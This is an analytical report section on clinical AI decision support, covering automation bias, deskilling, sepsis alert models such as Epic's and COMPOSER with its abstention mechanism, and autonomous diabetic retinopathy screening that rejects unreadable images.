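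Both groups worked with AI, so the trial does not show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem even though it did not remove it.

Some of this bias may not be specific to advice from machines. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. Telling clinicians that a recommendation comes from software may therefore do little to make them question it.

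### Explanations as a remedy

If clinicians can see how a system reached its answer, they might notice when the reasoning is bad. The FDA relies on a similar idea when it exempts software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

The Michigan experiment tested this by showing about half of the clinicians an explanation with each estimate, which was a chest X-ray highlighting the regions that influenced the model. Some of the biased models' explanations should have revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80.

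Clinicians who saw these explanations still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, compared with 11.3 for those who saw only the estimate. The 2.3-point difference (interval −2.7 to 7.2) could easily be due to chance. Highlighting an obvious flaw was not enough to restore clinicians to the accuracy they had without AI, but the study does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, since the upper end of the interval would be a meaningful recovery.

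Explanations seem to add little to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the image regions behind each prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

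A highlighted region shows the clinician where the model found its evidence, but not whether the inference from it was sound. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations, computed after the prediction, and may increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The review also suggests that AI helps most where its output is easy to check. An endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This would explain much of the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

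### Asking for the clinician's view first

Another remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring, and forming their own opinion first might give clinicians something to weigh the advice against. Radiologists in Germany read mammograms in this order, with a safety net described later in this report.

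*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before they answered with showing it afterwards. The 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on disagreements. 27 physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 answered alone, showed their answers to the AI and then decided whether to revise them.

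Physicians scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, while the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders (interval −1.7 to 7.6) was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

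Answering first therefore brought no measurable benefit and may have done some harm. But the study was a poor test of whether answering first protects physicians against bad advice, because the researchers had not planted any errors. The AI alone scored 87%, well above the physicians' 75%, so following it more closely would usually have raised their scores. Making physicians more independent could lower their average score and still protect them in the rare case where the AI was badly wrong. In the 146 cases where the AI's opinion came second, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52.

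The 75% baseline is also imperfect because it comes from first drafts, and physicians might have improved some of those answers on a second look even without AI.

The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, and in 48% when it had already read the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A second opinion is less useful when the first has influenced it, so software could store the model's analysis before giving it the physician's answer.

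*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found greater benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together. That also counts against having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output, though the same reservation applies if the AI in those studies was usually right. A convincing test would have to give clinicians wrong advice, either alongside the case or after they had answered, and compare how often they caught it.

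### Whether clinicians lose skill

Regular use of AI might also weaken clinicians' performance when it is switched off. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

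In the earlier period, endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the later period, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so another change over those months could have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger (median age 59, compared with 62 before) and a larger share were men, but the association remained after adjusting for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. If the endoscopists did lose skill, it seems to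 have been mainly in finding less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

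| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a small loss but not with one as large as the Polish estimate.

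Both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen's team suggests that any loss may fade once endoscopists stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not show a decline confined to those polyps.

AI could also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently, though the study included only six people.

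The Polish arrangement is relevant to systems that defer because they also give clinicians help on some cases and not on others. If switching between the two does reduce vigilance, clinicians will be less vigilant on the cases that the software declined to handle.

### When the clinician is the weaker partner

Using clinicians as a check on the machine is harder to defend when the machine is more accurate than they are. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was only two points higher with GPT-4 (76%) than without it (74%), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

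Everett's team reused these cases, and their more structured version of GPT-4 did help physicians, but it only brought their scores close to, not above, the AI's own. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of this kind in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently do better than the model alone.

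Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, which argues that adding humans to correct a superior AI is likely to make care worse. The essay relies on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people alone did better than AI alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The essay also cites the review by Liu's team, which found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone.

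One likely reason is that people also reject good advice. According to the essay, roughly three quarters of studies on the subject found this distrust of algorithms, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A physician lowers the joint score both by overruling a correct diagnosis and by accepting a wrong one.

These findings are a good reason not to assume that human review makes an accurate system safer, but a weaker reason to remove the clinician. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, where someone has already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. Clinicians using AI can also do worse than the AI alone but better than they would without it, and Liu's team did find that AI can improve clinicians' performance. Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have commercial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla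 has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The averages also don't show whether deferral works, because that depends on whether the model or the clinicians do better on the deferred cases. Suppose a model would diagnose 900 of 1,000 patients correctly and clinicians would get 750 right. The model defers the 100 cases it is least sure of, of which it would have gotten 50 right. If clinicians get 60 of those right, the total rises to 910, even though they are much less accurate than the model overall. If the cases are just as hard for clinicians and they get only 40 right, the total falls to 890.

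People and models seem to fail on different cases often enough to make this worth trying. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that compared medical professionals with five AI models on more than 2,100 written cases. Combinations of AI models beat 85% of the diagnosticians, but when the AI failed, people often knew the correct diagnosis.

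Those people had reached their diagnoses independently. A clinician who receives a deferred case with the model's uncertain guess may adopt that guess, as many of Dratsch's radiologists did with the suggestions they saw. If that happened in all 100 cases, clinicians would be right only 50 times, and deferring to them would have gained nothing.

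## Sepsis warnings that can say "indeterminate"

A sepsis model at the University of California San Diego makes no prediction for patients who differ too much from those in its training data, and labels them "indeterminate". Sepsis is a hard test for this approach. Early antibiotics save lives, so a missed case can be fatal. But the software recalculates each patient's risk every hour or even every 15 minutes, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

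### Epic's sepsis model

More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center. The model produced alerts in 18% of them but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. In most of the cases it found, clinicians had already given timely antibiotics. It flagged only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who had not received timely treatment.

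The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team discarded scores from after that point.

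Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from clinicians' own suspicions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites figures in which the model identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but 63% when using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when using only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. At one health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, which suggests alert fatigue as well as a weak model.

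Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

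Most alerts from the new version are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The new version also involves a crude form of abstention. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, began within that hour with no blood count available. Wong and colleagues excluded those patients from their accuracy figures, so the figures cover only cases where the model had enough data.

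### How COMPOSER recognizes unfamiliar patients

The San Diego model, COMPOSER, has a more general test for cases it should not score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues describe the model in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). Every hour, it takes in a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and a few other details such as age.

The model first gives less weight to old measurements. If a reading is *d* hours old, the model multiplies it by 2 × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−*a*²*d*/24))), where *a* is a number it learns separately for each type of measurement. A fresh reading keeps its full weight. When *a* is 1, its value at the start of training, a day-old reading counts for 54% and a two-day-old reading for 24%. Since the model expresses each reading as a distance from the average, this moves old readings toward the average. The designers wanted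 the model to account for the age of a reading without relying on how often staff take measurements, which depends on each hospital's routines.

An encoder, a small neural network, then compresses everything into a short list of numbers that represents the patient at that hour. COMPOSER compares this list with two collections of stored examples from the training data, called conformal sets. One contains hours from patients with sepsis, and the other hours from patients without it.

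The comparison uses conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new case by how unusual it is among known cases. Suppose the septic set had 1,000 examples and only 30 were at least as unusual as the new patient. The patient's p-value for that set would be 3%, below COMPOSER's cutoff of 5%, so the patient would not match it. If 200 of 1,000 non-septic examples were at least as unusual, the p-value for that set would be 20%, so the patient would match it and pass. COMPOSER labels patients as indeterminate only when they match neither set.

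A second small network, the risk predictor, then calculates a sepsis risk score between 0 and 1 for every patient who passes the test. An alarm goes off if the score is above the threshold.

Conformal prediction is attractive because it guarantees a limit on how often the test rejects familiar patients. If a new patient comes from the same population as the stored examples, the patient's rank among them is a matter of chance, so the patient will fall among the most unusual 5% only about 5% of the time, however good or bad the model is. But the guarantee does not limit how often the test accepts unfamiliar patients, or make the risk scores of accepted patients correct.

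COMPOSER also doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee, because its stored examples are not a random sample. The designers chose them according to how much data was missing and how far off the model's prediction was, using cutoffs that favored catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. That is probably why the test rejected between 14% and 25% of hours, even at the hospital that supplied the training data. An "unfamiliar" patient therefore doesn't resemble the selected training examples, but may be ordinary apart from a few missing blood tests.

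### How much abstention reduced false alarms

The researchers tested COMPOSER on records from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, which had supplied no training data. Across more than six million hourly windows, the model labelled roughly 20% of non-septic windows and 8% of septic ones as indeterminate. The researchers used two sets partly to reject fewer septic windows. Typically, about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic windows rejected, so most of those the model did not score in one window got a score in another.

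In Emory's intensive care unit, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a baseline neural network. The table converts these and other units' rates to a 20-bed unit. The researchers compared COMPOSER with Epic's original model only in San Diego.

| Unit | Compared with | False alarms per hour, comparison model | False alarms per hour, COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
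| Emory intensive care | Baseline network | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Emory emergency department | Baseline network | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| San Diego intensive care | Epic's model | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| San Diego emergency department | Epic's model | 1.0 | 0.9 |

COMPOSER had almost no advantage over Epic's model on false alarms in the emergency department, where San Diego later deployed it. But it warned earlier there, a median of 1.0 hour before clinicians suspected infection, compared with 0.1 hours for Epic's model.

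Comparing COMPOSER with the baseline network does not isolate the effect of abstention, because COMPOSER also handles old measurements and compresses the data differently. But a rough estimate is possible. In Emory's intensive care unit, the baseline raised false alarms in 33% of non-septic hours and COMPOSER in 9%. COMPOSER withheld a score for about a quarter of non-septic hours in intensive care. If those hours were as prone to false alarms as the rest, abstention would account for a little over a third of the drop. It could account for the whole drop only if at least 85% of those hours would otherwise have set off a false alarm.

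The size of the reduction also calls for some caution. Shashikumar and colleagues report almost the same positive predictive value for both models in this unit, 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the baseline. Only 3% of hours were septic, so given its false alarms, the baseline could not have had a predictive value much above 9%, unless the researchers counted alarms differently when measuring false alarms and predictive value.

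Abstention did not make the alarm threshold carry over reliably between hospitals either. The researchers set it to detect 80% of septic hours in the training data, but it detected 70.5% in Emory's emergency department. The conformity test can reject unusual patients, but it does not correct a score that has shifted slightly for everyone.

### What happened when nurses received the alerts

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments, where it went live in December 2022. When a nurse opened the record of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert appeared with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify the physician immediately,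 which a secure chat inside the alert made easy.

The hospital sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open patients' records often. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and could miss an alert that appears only when a record is open. Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts per month, and nurses left the record without answering the alert in only 5.9% of cases. In more than half of the responses, they said they would notify the physician.

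The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for season, severity of illness and other factors predicted 11.4% without the alert (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). That is 22 fewer deaths than predicted. Clinicians also completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an expected 48.4%.

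More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths comes from the statistical adjustment. The actual death rate before the launch was 10.3%, only 0.8 percentage points higher than the rate afterwards. Some adjustment was necessary because the later period was mostly winter, when sepsis patients do worse. But the model's data included only two earlier winters, both during the Covid pandemic.

The departments also recorded more patients with sepsis, about 7.2 per day before the launch and 7.9 after it, which works out to roughly 0.74 deaths per day before and 0.75 after. Winter may explain the extra cases. But the study's definition of sepsis required at least four days of antibiotics, so if the alert led doctors to treat more patients with mild infections, it would have added survivors to the group and lowered its death rate. Patients' organ function at the onset of sepsis was about the same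 in both periods, though, which weighs against this explanation.

Mortality fell significantly at the safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients, but not at the specialist referral center. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that patients at the referral center may have been too ill from other conditions for earlier treatment to help. They also point out that staff may have worked differently because they knew researchers were watching.

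Patients got antibiotics sooner when a nurse said they would notify the physician, which is a plausible way for the alert to save lives. But nurses presumably did so most often when a patient looked seriously ill, and those patients might have received prompt treatment anyway. The study did not measure harms such as unnecessary antibiotics in patients who turned out not to have sepsis.

Even if the whole reduction in deaths was real, the study cannot show how much of it came from abstention, because the conformity test, the risk score, the nurse alerts and months of staff training were all introduced together. Abstention may have helped nurses take the alerts seriously by reducing false alarms, but a better risk score or less frequent alerts could have done the same. Researchers would have to run the same alert with and without the conformity test to measure the effect of abstention.

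### What to do with an indeterminate patient

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not readily obvious" how clinicians should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low score. In the San Diego deployment, an alert appeared only when the score crossed the threshold, so neither kind of patient would have triggered one.

The distinction is hard to use because an indeterminate patient is, on average, much more like a low-risk patient than like one who needs urgent attention. In the published figures for Emory's intensive care unit, about 3% of all hours were septic. COMPOSER rejects septic hours only half as often as non-septic ones, so about 1.5% of indeterminate hours would have been septic, compared with 0.9% of hours without an alarm and 24% of hours with one.

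The label would also appear far more often than an alarm. About a quarter of intensive care hours are indeterminate, so roughly five patients in a 20-bed unit would have the label at any time. If each label interrupted a nurse, the interruptions would take up more attention than the reduction in false alarms had saved. A note in the record that doesn't alert anyone would avoid this, but Jabbour's team found that clinicians can also do worse when they know a model has abstained.

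The designers suggest separating indeterminate cases by cause. A patient who lacks recent laboratory results might need another blood test, while one with complete but unusual results might need a doctor's assessment. Staff would then have a specific task when the software defers to them. Missing data matters because it can produce a low score in a patient with no obvious signs of sepsis and so give staff false confidence.

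The researchers also suggest tracking the share of indeterminate cases each week or month and retraining the model if it rises. This seems the more practical use of the label. A rising share could reveal a new laboratory system or a different mix of patients before anyone noticed the predictions getting worse, and tracking it would add no work for nurses.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

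A later version, COMPOSER-LLM, passes some cases to another piece of software before deciding whether to alert anyone. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) call patients with a risk score between 0.5 and 0.75 "uncertain". These patients pass the conformity test, unlike the "indeterminate" ones, but their scores are close to the model's threshold.

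If the score is above 0.75, the system issues an alert without using a language model. If the score is in the uncertain range, the language model Mixtral searches the clinical notes for signs such as fever or low urine output. It answers each question about these signs three times, and the system takes the majority answer. A statistical calculator then uses the signs to rank 19 possible diagnoses, including heart failure, influenza and other conditions that resemble sepsis. The system issues an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection in the notes.

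In a test on 754 emergency visits in 2024, adding the language model to COMPOSER raised its positive predictive value from 25.1% to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. In a 20-bed unit, the time between false alarms would grow from about an hour and a half to almost six hours. The language model did much worse when the researchers asked it directly whether a patient had sepsis, detecting only 34.4% of cases in an earlier set of patients. This suggests that it was more useful for finding facts in the notes than for making the diagnosis.

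The improvement comes partly from how the researchers counted alerts. Sepsis anywhere in the top five diagnoses could trigger an alert, which counted as a success if the patient had sepsis but as false only if the patient didn't and sepsis ranked first. A nurse would still have had to deal with the alert if sepsis ranked second. A simpler version that estimated only the likelihood of sepsis had a predictive value of 36.3%.

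Doctors who reviewed 50 of the false alarms agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The researchers see this as a sign that even the false alarms would be useful. But alerts in the uncertain range already required a suspected infection, and the reviewers were on the research team.

Using the notes may also bring back a weakness of Epic's first model. If a doctor has already written that an infection is likely, software that finds this sentence is partly reporting the doctor's suspicion. That could still help a nurse who has not read the note, but it would be less useful for finding patients whom everyone has overlooked. Staff saw no alerts during the test, so it provides no evidence on patient outcomes.

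### How staff respond to sepsis alerts

An alert can help a patient only if someone acts on it. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, requires clinicians to evaluate each alert on a page in the patient's record. In a 2022 study, Adams and colleagues used it to monitor 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of such trials, notes that the outcome analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had identified before they received antibiotics. Among these patients, fewer died and organ failure was less severe when a clinician confirmed the alert.

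*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. At the hospital in that paper, the designers had followed clinicians' advice and made the software wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. The alerts would come somewhat later, but staff would find them easier to believe.

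But nobody assigned clinicians at random to confirm alerts. Those who confirmed them quickly may have had fewer patients, or patients whose sepsis was easier to recognize and treat. The study also did not compare hospitals with the alert to hospitals without it, so it is stronger evidence for prompt responses than for the software.

Randomized trials of sepsis alerts are scarce. The largest recent one, SCREEN (JAMA, 2025), used a simple rule with no machine learning or option to abstain. An alert appeared if a ward patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It went to nurses and physicians, with a recommended sequence of tests and treatments. The trial covered 60,055 patients at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. All wards began with the alerts hidden and switched them on in a random order.

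Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, reports death rates of 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After adjustment for time period and differences between wards, the alerts were associated with a 15% lower risk of death (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Some adjustment was essential because more wards had the alerts later in the pandemic, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group arrived with Covid, compared with 5.2% in the group without alerts. But because the benefit appears only after adjustment, the evidence for it depends on whether the statistical model correctly separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the JAMA article for not discussing the lack of a difference in the unadjusted rates.

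The trial also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 20% higher odds of starting dialysis, 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. These results depend on the same kind of adjustment as the reduction in deaths, so accepting the benefit while dismissing the harms would be inconsistent.

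Evidence on machine-learning alerts is more limited. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies had measured the alerts' effects in practice. In one of them, a randomized trial at a Thai hospital, 68.4% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had the alert, compared with 60.1% when they did not. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so any effect on survival would probably be small.

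Epic's original model has also done well in one small randomized trial, despite its poor accuracy at Michigan. The hospital combined the model's warning with an automatic message to a pharmacist. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and median days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. Boussina and colleagues caution that no one has yet reproduced this result elsewhere. If it holds, a hospital with a mediocre model may gain more by sending its warnings to someone who can speed up treatment than by teaching the model to abstain.

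## Retinal screening that refuses unreadable images

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some of their vision to it each year. Treatment works best when it starts early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. Several AI systems now diagnose the condition from photographs taken in an ordinary clinic, with no eye specialist involved.

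COMPOSER withholds a score when a patient's data look unlike its training data. Retinal screening systems withhold a result mainly when the photograph is too poor to read. They report this, and the patient is told to go elsewhere.

### From the photograph to a result

The best-known of these systems is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to diagnose without a clinician interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it in ten US primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The manufacturer funded the trial.

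A staff member at the practice takes two photographs of each eye. In the trial, these operators had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. Within seconds, a first algorithm checks whether the four images show the right part of the retina and whether their focus, color and exposure are adequate. If not, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils, waits up to 30 minutes and makes up to three more attempts.

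Once the images pass the quality check, a second algorithm looks for signs of disease, such as small hemorrhages, and combines them into a single result. Patients with more than mild retinopathy, or with swelling in the central retina (macular edema), should see an eye specialist. The others should repeat the test in 12 months. If every attempt to get readable images fails, the system reports insufficient image quality, and the patient needs to see a specialist.

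About 65% of participants completed the photographs on the first attempt, and two retakes without drops raised that to 76%. Most of the rest succeeded on the first attempt after the drops. Coverage therefore depends heavily on whether the clinic can spare half an hour for about a quarter of its patients.

### Counting patients who got no result

A specialist reading center graded separate, more detailed photographs of the participants' eyes, and its grades served as the correct answers. Of the 852 people with a complete grading, IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96.1%). It detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The published figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, differ slightly from these raw proportions because they come from a statistical model.

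Those figures leave out the 33 people whose images the system could not read, ten of whom had the disease. There are two other ways to count them.

| Treatment of the 33 unreadable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Counted as failures | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| Counted as referrals | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

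If unreadable images count as failures, sensitivity measures how often the software itself gives the right answer. It then falls below the trial's 85% target but stays above the 75% that the statistical test had to rule out. If they count as referrals, sensitivity measures how often the process sends someone with the disease to a specialist, and it is slightly higher than the published figure. Specificity is the same in both rows because none of the 23 healthy people with unreadable images got the all-clear.

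Counting refused images as referrals suits a clinic whose patients do go to the specialist. But it also lets a system raise its sensitivity by refusing difficult images. A system that refused every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so readers can guard against this by also checking specificity and coverage.

Sending these patients to a specialist was reasonable in this trial. Ten of the 33 (30%) had the disease, compared with 4% of those the system cleared and 73% of those it flagged. COMPOSER's indeterminate patients, by contrast, closely resembled those who had not set off an alarm. But the group was small, and the shares would probably be lower in an ordinary practice because the trial deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

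One reason for the higher risk is that some eye diseases also spoil the photograph. Of the 73 participants who lacked either a reading from the software or a complete reference grading, 48% had lenses that were cloudy or could not be graded, compared with 10% of the other participants. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites earlier research in which half of patients with unreadable images had some kind of significant eye disease. An unreadable photograph can therefore be a sign of a cataract that may need treatment, although it can also have a cause unrelated to the eye, such as a room that is too bright.

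Ophthalmologists also miss cases. Abràmoff's team cites studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR identified 37 of 38 people with sight-threatening disease.

### Rejection rates outside the trial

In routine use, rejection rates can be far higher. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) used the system on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. They did not use pupil-dilating drops or retake images the software rejected. The software judged the images of 26.1% of patients unreadable, and staff could not obtain a full set of images for another 10.5%. The remaining 63.4% got a result.

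That is almost exactly the share of participants in the US trial who succeeded on the first attempt. The two groups of patients differed in many ways, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that most of the gap between 63% and 96% comes from the retakes and the drops. The German researchers avoided drops because drops can harm people at risk of one type of glaucoma, and because the researchers wanted a procedure that works where no ophthalmologist is available.

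Patients with unreadable images were older, with an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who received a result. The system could analyze only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm. Practice helped at least one operator, a medical student whose share of unreadable images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

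Leaving out abstentions changes the accuracy figures much more here than in the US trial. IDx-DR's severity grade matched an ophthalmologist's examination in 54.2% of the patients it graded, but in only 34.2% of all patients examined. The second figure is lower because it counts every missing result as a mismatch. When the two grades differed, IDx-DR usually overestimated severity, which can also lead to unnecessary specialist visits.

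A low rejection rate can also be a fault. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a different system in India that rejected only four of 686 eyes. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 unreadable, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The software seems to have given results for eyes whose images were too poor to assess. It also detected only 26.5% of macular edema cases.

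People disagree about which images are readable, so there is no fixed standard for judging which of these systems is too strict. In the US program covered by the study of eye care providers, individual human readers called anywhere from 3% to 27% of images unreadable.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Under its existing screening program, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was supposed to give a result within ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried it.

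The model was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers set it to reject images below a certain standard. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They lost time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when a rejected image showed an eye that looked healthy to them. They also had to upload the images to a remote server over slow internet connections. At one clinic, patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and the nurse could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

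When the software rejected an image, the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. In Thailand, most patients with diabetes live at least 100 km from the provincial hospitals where ophthalmologists usually work, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. A patient whose photograph was too dark might therefore lose a day's wages making the trip.

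NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel that an immediate referral could involve. Those patients could presumably still have the older, slower screening, but they missed the chance of a quick result.

Chow's rule accounts for the burden of a referral, but its usual version assigns every referral the same penalty. The image-quality threshold should depend on whether the eye clinic is in the same building or a 200 km round trip away. Developers also have an incentive to set the threshold too high, even though patients then have to make additional journeys, because doing so makes the software look better if the published accuracy leaves out rejected images.

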